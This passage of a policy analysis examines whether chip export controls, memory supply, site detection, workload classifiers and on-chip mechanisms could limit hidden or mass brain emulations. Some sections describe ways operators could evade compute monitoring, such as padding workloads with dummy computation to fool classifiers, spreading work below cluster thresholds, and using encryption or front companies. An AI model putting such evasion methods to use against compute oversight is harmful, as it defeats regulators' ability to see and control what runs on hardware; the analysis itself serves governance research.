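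Sharing also gives operators a reason to use short-lived copies. If an operator starts a copy from the original scan and deletes it after an hour, the copy has little time to diverge, so it uses less memory than one that has been learning for years.

### Which lessons apply to emulations

For the single-copy aim, the most important lesson that carries over from AI models is that limits on training and controls at cloud companies do little once a file has leaked. But while anyone with a gaming card can run a fairly recent AI model in private, a hidden human emulation would need a data centre or over a thousand servers, so the likely offenders are companies, governments and very rich individuals. Ansari found no adequate mechanism against well-resourced deployers like these.

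The speed at which AI has spread to home computers could apply to a distilled emulation, but not to one that stores every synapse. If distillation reduced an emulated person to the size of a frontier AI model, the experience with GPT-4 suggests that further compression could allow the emulation to run on a gaming graphics card in a few years. Regulators would then have about as little control over a single copy as they now have over published AI weights.

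The comparison is more encouraging for the population aim. Serving AI to large numbers of people takes a lot of hardware, even though users share the model's weights. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that running models accounted for 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Running many emulations should be harder still, because each one needs much more memory, which different emulated people can't share. A count of the world's chips would therefore set a tighter limit on the number of emulated people than on the number of people using an AI model.

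Copies of the same person are an exception because they could share memory. An operator could run many more of them than the number of chips would suggest, though they would be slow and their total amount of thinking would rise much less. A hardware limit might still work if the concern is cheap labour, which depends on the amount of thinking. If the concern is votes, or the number of people an operator could mistreat, the regulator would also need to know how many separate copies each installation holds.

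## What chip controls and the chip and memory markets show

The number of chips in the world limits how many different people anyone could emulate, but a regulator can use that limit only by controlling who gets the chips. The United States has tried to control this since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its record is the best available test of excludability and supply concentration, though an imperfect one, because the American government wanted to slow a rival's AI industry and never tried to limit what people in general run on their chips.

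### What the American rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

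According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also meet a performance density threshold. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. BIS added this test in October 2023 because, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), it feared that buyers would combine many smaller data-centre chips to match a restricted one.

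The density test does not apply to gaming cards, so a card not designed or marketed for data centres is not controlled if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 exceed that figure, so exporting them to China requires authorisation. The older RTX 3090 is below it and has 24 gigabytes of memory.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has had its own category since December 2024. A Chinese company needs a licence to buy HBM sold on its own, while HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for that processor.

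In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips like the Nvidia H200 to China and began to consider applications case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American users, and an independent laboratory must test samples first.

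In November, BIS extended its controls to rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for chips going to any data centre that gives companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned customers. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

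The threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) equals the maximum output of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Together, those chips have 60 terabytes of memory, about 2 percent of what a human emulation needs at 16 bytes per synapse. A Chinese company that rented enough H100s to hold one emulation in memory would have 45 times the threshold's processing performance.

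Splitting the emulation between two sites would not get around the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds together separate data centres if a network lets them operate as one pool. Two sites that each ran one hemisphere of the same brain would almost certainly count as one pool.

### What the rules leave free

TPP is a poor measure of how useful a chip would be for an emulation. Most of an H100's TPP comes from tensor cores, which brain models hardly use, and memory capacity doesn't count toward TPP.

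Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules, and its TPP of about 2,400 is less than a sixth of the H100's. But it has 96 gigabytes of fast memory compared with the H100's 80, reads that memory somewhat faster, and has about two thirds of the H100's ordinary arithmetic speed. About 28,000 H20s could hold an emulation that needs 34,000 H100s, so the H20 may well have been the better chip for emulation, even though BIS allowed it. BIS didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, when Nvidia had been selling it freely for over a year.

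The January 2026 rule comes closer to what matters for brain emulation, because it limits memory bandwidth. It also requires the laboratory to check how much memory is packaged with the chip, but it doesn't limit the amount.

American export rules mostly don't cover ordinary servers. The eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, refers exporters to extra licence requirements for processors that perform at least 5 billion operations per second. Any modern laptop can do that, but the requirements concern military users and uses. A separate rule covers parts of any kind for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system with at least 100 petaflop/s of double-precision arithmetic in a limited space. At 10 trillion operations per second each, the 1,350 servers that could run a slow emulation would reach about 13 petaflop/s. Only an operator trying to reach human speed, with 40,000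 servers or more, would come under the supercomputer rule.

BIS has also given up on controlling exports of model weights, the files that make up a trained AI model. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of some models' weights, but BIS never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule removed it. Even if someone argued that an emulation was a kind of AI model, that control would no longer apply.

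A more basic gap is that these rules depend on where a customer is based, so an American company can buy as many accelerators as it can afford and run whatever it likes on them. Denying chips to China may not reduce the number in use. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because many other customers were waiting. If she is right, the rule moves chips from one owner to another, which would not advance the population aim.

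### How well exclusion has held

Smugglers have taken large numbers of chips past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because chips, though easy to count in a known building, are much harder to count once they have passed through several resellers.

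Prosecutions have involved smaller quantities. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or a sixth of what one emulation needs. Court cases are poor evidence of the total number smuggled, since they leave out smugglers who weren't caught.

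Rented computing was a larger gap, and it was legal for years. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give the agency authority over remote access, which makes the November rule less certain to survive a court challenge.

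Licensing can also approve the wrong buyer. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, which the Commerce Department cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found no staff or equipment at its address, and two analysts suspected it was a front for a restricted firm. That is only an allegation, but an emulation's owner could try to buy hardware through a front company too. A regulator that can't confirm whether a buyer has an office will also have trouble finding out what the buyer runs on its chips.

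The H200 sales are a confusing test. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But in July the head of BIS told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

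By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and Financial Express cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping them. It had sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. That would be only $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales or the count is too high.

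The Chinese government was the main barrier to H200 sales in China, because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether America could have kept the chips out. But it does suggest that a government can hold back large commercial shipments at its own border, since large internet companies buy openly and have a lot to lose.

China's domestic chip production further weakens exclusion. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post by a data-centre contractor, repeats an estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. This second-hand figure measures processing power and may not reflect the chips' memory. Even if the true number is half that, China has a substantial supply that American licences do not cover. Moreover, CerebroSim ran in Shenzhen without GPUs.

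### The parts an emulation would need

The shares in the table are rounded, and most date from 2025.

| Part | Main makers | American export controls | Users outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 80 percent or more of open-market sales | Licences for China and about 45 other countries; remote access since November 2026 | Some scientific computing |
| HBM | SK Hynix, more than half; Samsung and Micron, nearly all the rest | Licence for China if sold separately | Few |
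| Server DRAM | Samsung and SK Hynix, about a third each; Micron, about a quarter; China's CXMT, about 5 percent | No performance limit; restricted buyers and supercomputers only | Nearly every large organisation |
| Ordinary server processors | Intel, about 70 percent of standard (x86) units; AMD, nearly all the rest | Military uses and supercomputers | Nearly every large organisation |
| Gaming cards | Nvidia, over 90 percent | Only above a TPP of 4,800 | Tens of millions of players |
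| Networking | Broadcom and Nvidia lead; many others | Special equipment for linking computers; ordinary network cards exempt | Every data centre and telephone company |
| Neuromorphic chips | Intel and a few small firms; hardly any market | Probably an old category for "neural computers" | Research groups |

Supply is concentrated in nearly every row, but that alone does not make a part governable. Intel and AMD could in principle check who buys their server processors, but their customers include banks, hospitals and governments around the world. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to leave such non-AI computing alone. Only accelerators, HBM and neuromorphic chips have both few makers and few users unrelated to what the controls target.

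Export-control lists have long had a category for "neural computers", meaning devices built to mimic neurons, with hardware that can change the strength and number of its own connections. Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 seems to fit, because it can adjust its synapses as it runs. A GPU running the same brain emulation would not fit the category, which is defined by the hardware rather than the program.

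A regulator could easily track today's neuromorphic machines because there are so few. Emulating a human brain might take about 35,000 Hala Points, and Intel has announced only one. But the supply would be harder to control if demand grew. SpiNNaker2, a German neuromorphic chip, uses a 22-nanometre process, far behind the leading edge, so a factory could make similar chips without ASML's most advanced machines. A TPP threshold would probably not cover them either, because chips score highly on TPP by doing dense multiplication, and these chips do most of their work when a spike arrives.

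### Could the memory makers be the chokepoint?

An emulation needs far more memory than arithmetic, so a regulator might do better to watch memory than processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the HBM and over 90 percent of the DRAM. If those three reported their large customers to the regulator and refused to sell to suspicious ones, oversight might cover both accelerators and ordinary servers.

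The memory shortage that began in late 2025 is evidence for this idea. AI companies wanted more HBM, which takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so manufacturers had less capacity for other memory. The price of ordinary memory more than doubled within months, but IDC, a market research firm, expected DRAM output to grow by only about 16 percent in 2026. If all of that growth were a response to price, a 100 percent price increase would have brought 16 percent more supply, an elasticity of 0.16. The real elasticity must be lower, because output grows in most years anyway.

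Memory supply responds slowly because a new factory takes two years or more to build and equip, so a buyer refused by all three makers could not simply fund a competitor. Makers can also turn away whole groups of customers when they have a reason to. In December 2025, for example, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger buyers.

The trouble is that one emulation needs little memory compared with what the market sells. The roughly 1.2 billion smartphones and 250 million personal computers sold each year contain about 14 exabytes of DRAM, assuming 8 gigabytes per phone and 16 per computer. An emulation's 2.7 petabytes is about one five-thousandth of that, and counting servers would make the share even smaller. Large companies routinely place orders of that size, and a buyer could spread the purchase over a year and several resellers.

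A shortage would not price out a determined buyer either. At $4 per gigabyte, roughly the price of server memory before the shortage, 2.7 petabytes costs $11 million, and at $15 it costs $40 million. That would stop most hobbyists but not a government or a billionaire, who are the more likely offenders. A regulator who restricted memory tightly enough to prevent one hidden emulation would also make phones, cars and hospital computers more expensive worldwide.

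Controlling only new memory would not help much either, because an emulation could run on servers already in use. Manufacturers sell about 12 million servers a year, so if they last five years, some 60 million are in use. An emulation would need 1,350 servers with 2 terabytes of memory each, which is one in 44,000 of that total. Most servers have much less memory than that. With 256 gigabytes each, an emulation would need about 10,500 of them, unless the owner moved memory modules from several machines into one.

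Older servers could also run an emulation. A two-processor server from 2021 can hold several terabytes of memory and read it at about 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the 900 assumed for a new one. 1,350 of these older servers would take between one and three and a half minutes to emulate each second of brain activity. Companies retire millions of such servers, and nobody keeps a register of where they go.

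The three large makers also have a growing competitor in China, CXMT, which makes modern DRAM without ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its output, about 5 percent of the world's, would be enough for at least 250 emulations a year. ASML's monopoly therefore gives a regulator much more control over the best accelerators than over ordinary memory.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better chokepoint because nearly all of it goes into accelerators, so controls would affect few others, mostly supercomputing centres. But a regulator who controls accelerators already controls most HBM, so monitoring HBM makers would mainly provide a way to check the regulator's count of accelerators.

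Memory works much better as a limit on a large population. A million emulations of different people would need 2,700 exabytes, nearly 200 years' supply of the DRAM that goes into phones and personal computers. Smuggling and second-hand buying could not plausibly supply that much. Copies of one person are again the exception. If they can't form new memories, each needs only about 10 terabytes of its own, so a million would need 10 exabytes. That is less than one year's supply for phones and computers, but still far too much to buy discreetly.

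### If an emulation needs accelerators by the thousand

The table compares chip flows with the number of chips that emulations would need if they had to run on accelerators. It assumes 2.7 petabytes of memory per emulation and 141 gigabytes per H200. It does not account for whether the chips would be fast enough or in one place.

| Chips | Number | Emulations they could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for remote access | 750 H100s | 0.02 |
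| Held by one large Chinese internet company | 10,000 H200s | 0.5 |
| Smuggled into China in 2024, middle estimate | 140,000, counted as H100s | 4 |
| Made in China in 2026, estimated | 390,000 H200-equivalents | 20 |
| Reported waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 H200s | 31 |

This is a poor record for the single-copy aim. The chips smuggled in one year could have supplied four emulations, while the American government was trying hard to prevent smuggling. The comparison slightly understates how well the controls work, because smuggled chips end up with many buyers, and one buyer collecting 34,000 would attract more attention than dozens collecting a thousand each. But buyers who can get chips legally don't need to smuggle them, and the large AI companies already own enough for an emulation.

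The same numbers are encouraging for the aim of limiting the population of emulations. Four emulations, or even 31, are too few to make up an electorate or a labour force. Controls that leak at this rate could keep the number of emulations to a small multiple of the legal limit, if the law applied to everyone and not just companies from certain countries. No government has tried a limit of that kind on accelerators.

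Enforcement would also have to be steady. Within a year, American policy on the H200 went from near-prohibition to licensed sales, and the supplier then stopped shipping. The November rule allows some later correction, because a foreign data centre needs a new authorisation if it starts to provide restricted access with chips it already has, according to National Law Review. But the chips will keep working if the owner ignores this requirement. The owner of an emulation can store it until the rules loosen, then buy chips that will run for years after the rules tighten again.

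None of this would constrain a distilled emulation. Each would need 8 to 16 H100s, so a Chinese company could rent enough computing for about 50 to 95 of them without reaching the November threshold.

### If ordinary machines are enough

Export controls would be almost useless against a single emulation running on ordinary servers. No performance threshold covers the parts, the makers have too many other customers to investigate each one, and the machines already sold would be enough to run it. A regulator might learn about it from an employee or from the theft of the emulation file, but probably not from the hardware market.

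Even slow emulations of a million different people would need 1.35 billion servers, which is over a century of current production. Copies of one person would fit in far fewer servers but run more slowly. For example, 51,000 servers, enough for a large data centre, could hold 10,000 copies that can't form new memories. Each copy would have about five servers, and at one spike per second the copies would run at least 8,000 times slower than real time. One day of experience would take more than 20 years, unless the software could use one reading of the shared wiring for many copies at once.

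## Finding the sites, recognising the work and counting emulations

Smugglers and second-hand dealers could supply hardware for emulations regardless of the export rules. A regulator would therefore also need to find the buildings where emulations run, tell that work apart from other computing, and count the emulations.

### Finding the sites

A large data centre is hard to conceal because it draws a lot of electricity and turns almost all of it into heat. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment, infrared cameras can detect its heat, and the electricity company knows how much power it draws. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready to use for finding large clusters. But it cautions that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

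An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. The table also includes, at one kilowatt each, the ordinary servers that could run a slow emulation.

| Site | Power | Similar to | What it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 28 MW | 23,000 American homes | One emulation, if software can compress its synapse data by about 40 percent |
| 1,350 ordinary servers | 1.4 MW | 1,200 homes | One slow emulation that can't form new memories |
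| 200 H100s | 280 kW | A large supermarket | No synapse-level emulation, since the memory holds less than one bit per synapse |
| 16 H100s | 22 kW | 19 homes | One or two distilled emulations |

The 28-megawatt site would need its own power connection, while the two smallest sites could use the existing supply of a shop or workshop.

Nobody seems to have established the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find, but heat output gives a rough idea. In thermal images from the American Landsat satellites, each pixel covers about 100 by 100 metres of ground, an area that receives about 10 megawatts from the midday sun. Inside one pixel, a 28-megawatt site would give off nearly three times as much heat as the sun delivers, the 1,350 servers 14 percent as much, the 200 H100s 3 percent and the 16 H100s 0.2 percent. Some commercial satellites take much sharper thermal images, which might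 show the warm vents of a 1.4-megawatt site but would also show those of bakeries, laundries and factories.

The owner of the ordinary servers might be able to run them in a commercial data centre instead of a secret building. An order for 1.4 megawatts would be unremarkable there, and a regulator could not tell from a satellite image which customer was doing what.

No single method is likely to be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes locating the world's AI chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers might be the most useful for detecting an emulation, because even a site that looks ordinary from outside needs people to install and repair its hardware. But a few technicians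 can look after 1,350 servers, and they may not know what the servers are running.

### Limits on cluster size

A government could avoid searching for every small site by requiring anyone with a cluster above a certain size to declare it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, drafted an agreement with a very low limit, which would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

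The 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a much higher limit. It required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. It takes about 100,000 H100s to reach that speed in 16-bit operations.

| Rule or proposal | Largest cluster it leaves alone | Synapse-level emulations that would fit | Distilled emulations that would fit |
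|---|---|---|---|
| American order of 2023 | 100,000 H100s | 3 | 6,000–12,500 |
| American remote-access rule of November 2026 | 750 H100s | 0.02 | 47–94 |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 0.0005 | 1–2 |

A limit of 16 would therefore cover any synapse-level emulation that ran on AI chips, with a margin of about 2,000, but it would permit a distilled emulation, if distillation works.

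The limit is a poor fit for distilled emulations because Scher and colleagues designed it to prevent the training of new AI models while letting people keep using existing ones. They acknowledge that if a model could do catastrophic harm just by running, controls would also have to cover running it, and would be more invasive. Emulations raise the same problem, since mistreating one requires only running a finished file.

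The draft also expresses its limit as 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which suits emulations better than a limit on operations. But it applies only to AI chips, so it would miss the 1,350 ordinary servers. Extending it to ordinary servers would catch them, but also even a single server with 2 terabytes of memory, which many companies use for databases.

Someone could try to evade the limit by spreading an emulation over about 2,100 sites with 16 H100s each. The draft treats machines as one cluster if they are connected by links carrying more than 25 gigabits per second. At human speed, each site might have to receive up to 5 terabits of spikes per second, so staying below 25 gigabits per second could make the emulation run 200 times slower. The chips alone would cost about a billion dollars. Ordinary servers would run the same emulation faster for a small fraction of that, so the gap in coverage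 matters more than this loophole.

### Recognising the work

Once a regulator knows about a site, it has to find out what the computers are doing. For AI, this works fairly well when the operator cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The classifiers use measurements such as power, network traffic, and how busy the processor cores and memory are. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. No one seems to have tested a classifier on a large brain simulation either, so what follows is a prediction based on how the programs work.

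An emulation should differ from an AI model in at least three measurable ways:

- **Memory access.** AI models keep a chip's arithmetic circuits busy, while an event-driven emulation with simple neurons spends most of its time reading scattered data.
- **Network traffic.** Computers that train an AI model together exchange large blocks of data at intervals. For INTELLECT-1, a model that several distant sites trained together, the interval was 38 minutes. The parts of an emulation have to exchange small messages every few milliseconds of simulated time for as long as it runs.
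- **Stored state.** A training run ends after weeks or months, and the weights usually stay fixed from then on. An emulation's owner might keep its state for decades, and if the emulation learns, that state never stops changing.

Some scientific programs also read scattered data and send small messages at a steady rate. The hardest to distinguish from an emulation would be a research simulation with the same number of neurons but random wiring. It would contain no person, but its power draw and traffic could be almost the same. A classifier could at best find brain-like simulations, so an inspector would have to find out whether a simulation was of a real person's brain and, if so, whose.

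Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms, because emulations would be rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 data centres secretly ran emulations, and that a classifier was 95 percent accurate both for these sites and for the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the sites running emulations and about 500 others. Inspectors could probably visit them all, but checking a million server rooms would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

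A chip's owner could make an emulation even harder to recognise by disguising it. An emulation leaves most of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle, so the owner could run meaningless multiplications on them until the power draw resembled that of AI training. The owner could also send dummy messages to hide the rhythm of the spikes. Both tricks would use extra electricity, but the owner might not mind.

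### What encryption would hide

Confidential computing keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, inside a protected area of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read. An emulation's owner could use it to hide the emulation, including the person's thoughts, from a cloud company. The company would still see how many chips the customer rented, how much power they drew and how much traffic passed between them.

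For now there is also a practical obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that confidential computing did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had indicated that it would.

The same technology could help a regulator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, describes how a developer and an evaluator could agree on a test program that both have read. The program runs on the developer's private model and the evaluator's private questions, and each side learns only the final result. A program for emulations might report only how many were present. The board warns that this confidentiality would probably not hold against every government. A more basic problem is that nobody has written a program that can recognise an emulation.

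A regulator could approve a list of programs it understands and treat anything else on a large cluster as a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest a list of this kind for AI training methods. A critic of such inspections has argued that no one could ever recognise an emulation from its program, because of a result in computer science called Rice's theorem. It proves that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. An approved list doesn't need such a procedure, because the regulator only has to understand the programs on the list. This approach would work in monitored facilities, though it would inconvenience people who write unusual software. It wouldn't help with computers that the regulator hasn't found.

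The same critic mentioned homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. This would hide an emulation even from someone who could read all the computer's memory. But it typically makes programs at least a thousand times slower. If it slowed an emulation to a thousandth of human speed, one day of experience would take nearly three years.

### On-chip mechanisms

Chips could also help to enforce the rules. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari reviews twenty hardware mechanisms, which are separate from his twenty controls on running AI models. He rates each from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on his own assessment rather than a formal survey of experts. The mechanisms that an international treaty would most need are the least mature. They include counters that record how many operations a chip performs, cryptographic proof of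 how a model was trained, and off-switches built into the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough.

His review doesn't consider emulations. The table sorts the twenty by how they would apply to an emulation, and several of the placements are matters of judgment.

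| Use on an emulation | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Without change (13) | Cloud usage records, customer identity checks, power monitoring, chip location tracking, chip registries, licences that a chip must renew, physical inspection, cloud access controls, networking limits, off-switches, remote disablement, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment |
| After redesign (6) | Workload classifiers, operation counters, protected areas that report on a program, separate processors that check a chip's work, joint approval of large runs, licensing above a compute threshold |
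| Not at all (1) | Proof of training |

Most compute governance mechanisms carry over to brain emulation hardware because they control chips or customers, regardless of which program runs. Those that need redesigning would mostly need new units and thresholds. Proof of training is useless because copying a finished emulation requires no training.

Networking limits might work better on emulations than on AI. One proposal would restrict each chip to less than 1 gigabyte per second of communication with chips outside a small authorised group. AI developers are learning to train models with very little communication, so the limit may soon stop constraining them. An emulation can't reduce its communication in the same way, because every spike has to arrive. At 16 bytes per synapse, an H100 holds 5 billion synapses, which could need up to 40 gigabytes of spikes per second if nearly all their input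 came from other groups of chips. In that case the emulation would still run, but about forty times slower, so an employer would get much less work from it.

Location tracking works only if a chip is online, and this weakness matters more for emulations because a hidden one might not need an internet connection. Several servers at known places send the chip a coded question, and the delay before its reply limits how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such a network would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But if the chips were offline, the regulator would learn only that they had stopped responding, and the emulation could keep running unless the chips were designed to stop working whenever they missed a check.

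Off-switches would raise a new ethical problem. In one design, thousands of small circuits across the chip each need a regularly renewed licence, and without it they introduce faults that stop the chip. If the chip were running an emulation, these faults could damage the only up-to-date record of a person's mind. An owner could also hold the emulation hostage by refusing to make backups and warning the regulator that switching off the chips would kill somebody. A design that slows an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its speed would be gentler, since an emulation in a simulated room would not notice the change.

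Tampering is another way around the rules. Ansari thinks a government laboratory could defeat the protections on an individual chip by cutting into it and altering its circuits, but that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. This reasoning applies to an emulation on 34,000 H100s but not to a distilled emulation, for which the laboratory would have to alter only 16.

Ordinary server processors and chips already in use would have none of these mechanisms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing AI hardware. These could measure how much energy each chip uses and when it communicates, but not what it computes. They would supply the measurements that a workload classifier needs, but the classifier still could not distinguish an emulated person from a random network.

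Experts disagree widely about whether countries that distrust each other could rely on hardware verification. The most optimistic estimate the board reports is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it's impossible. Emulations are probably further off than advanced AI, which leaves more time to develop the mechanisms. But governments can impose these mechanisms most easily while a few firms make all the advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this concentration may last only until between 2032 and 2036.

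### What to count

Counting chips doesn't tell a regulator how many people they emulate. For cheap labour and mistreatment, a more useful quantity is the number of copies multiplied by their speed:

total thinking = number of copies × average speed relative to a human

Ten copies running at human speed provide a total of ten years of experience per calendar year. So does one copy at ten times human speed, or 1,000 copies at a hundredth of human speed. The number of separate copies matters more for voting, so a regulator may need to know both the number of copies and the total experience they provide per year.

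The same hardware cap allows very different numbers of emulations. The table assumes a cap of one million H100s and an average firing rate of one spike per second. Its figures for total thinking are based on the memory traffic given in the LessWrong post on emulation costs, the detailed mouse simulation on Fugaku, and the estimated size of a distilled emulation.

| Kind of emulation | Copies the chips could hold | Total thinking |
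|---|---|---|
| Different people, event-driven, 16 bytes per synapse | 29 | 28–83 |
| Different people, event-driven, 4 bytes per synapse | 118 | 28–83 |
| Copies of one person, unable to form new memories | 7,700 | 28–83 |
| Different people, clock-driven, 16 bytes per synapse | 29 | 1–2.5 |
| Different people, with neurons as detailed as Fugaku's | 29 at most | 0.03 |
| Distilled emulations at human speed | 62,500–125,000 | 62,500–125,000 |

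The synapse-level totals are probably too high, because human-scale simulations have been so slow, but the range is still enormous. A cap that allowed a small village of emulations could allow a city of them after a breakthrough in distillation. To keep the number of emulations constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap by a factor of a thousand or more, when companies would already own the chips.

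Separate limits on memory capacity and memory speed would work better than a single limit on operations. Capacity determines how many different people an installation can hold, and speed largely determines how much thinking event-driven emulations can do. A chip's data sheet lists both. These limits would still miss distilled emulations and copies that share memory.

A more direct method would be to meter simulated time. A licence could allow an operator a set number of simulated hours per month, and a protected area of the chip could count the time steps and report the total. This would work only for operators who declare their emulations and use approved software, but those operators might well run most emulations.

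### Units on neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips make measurement harder. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that AI regulation relies on assumptions that don't hold for these chips. One is that more floating-point operations mean more capability, but neuromorphic chips compute with spikes and may perform few such operations. Another is that an auditor can inspect a fixed set of weights. A neuromorphic chip may change its weights as it runs, and outsiders may be unable to read them.

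Their main example is IBM's NorthPole. In a test with a small language model, 16 NorthPole cards produced about 42 tokens per second per watt, about 73 times the H100's 0.58. The comparison overstates NorthPole's advantage, because it processed 28 requests at once and the H100 only one. The model was also an ordinary language model rather than a spiking network, so engineers could have counted its operations. The argument about units is stronger for chips like Intel's Loihi 2, whose activity depends on how many neurons fire.

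Kashif and colleagues propose two replacements. Regulators could require manufacturers to publish the energy a chip uses to produce one answer on a standard test. They could also track the share of synapses that change in a given period. A sudden jump in that share would show that a system had started to learn or that somebody had tampered with it.

Neither would give a count of emulations. An emulation doesn't produce separate answers, so the nearest equivalent to energy per answer would be energy per spike arriving at a synapse. Published measurements of this differ by a factor of 37 between ordinary servers and Graphcore's AI chips, so a 10-megawatt site could support between an eighth of a human-speed emulation and about four and a half. Efficiency on a small test can also be misleading. Each NorthPole card has only 192 megabytes of on-chip memory, so one emulation would need about 14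 million cards. At 42 watts each, they would draw nearly 600 megawatts, far more than the H100s. The share of changing synapses might instead help show how far copies of one person had diverged.

Memory is the unit that transfers best from GPUs to neuromorphic chips, because an inspector can count bytes on both. The exception would be analogue chips that store each connection as a physical property of a component, where the inspector would have to count components.

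### The legal cost of reaching small machines

If small computers could run emulations, a regulator pursuing the single-copy aim would have to search private property. Scher and colleagues, who are willing to halt AI progress for decades, doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

Existing US law would limit the use of thermal cameras to find hidden hardware. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had carried out a search, and so needed a warrant, when they pointed a thermal camera at a man's house to detect heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. Sixteen H100s in a basement would give off heat in much the same way, so police could not scan the homes in a neighbourhood for them without a warrant. A warehouse would probably have less protection than a home.

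Built-in monitoring would face opposition too. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into it, so no court decided whether the government could force a company to comply. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar resistance to monitoring firmware, though they think large AI companies may cooperate. They conclude that the main obstacle is political, not technical, which is hard to reconcile with Ansari's finding that few of the mechanisms are ready.

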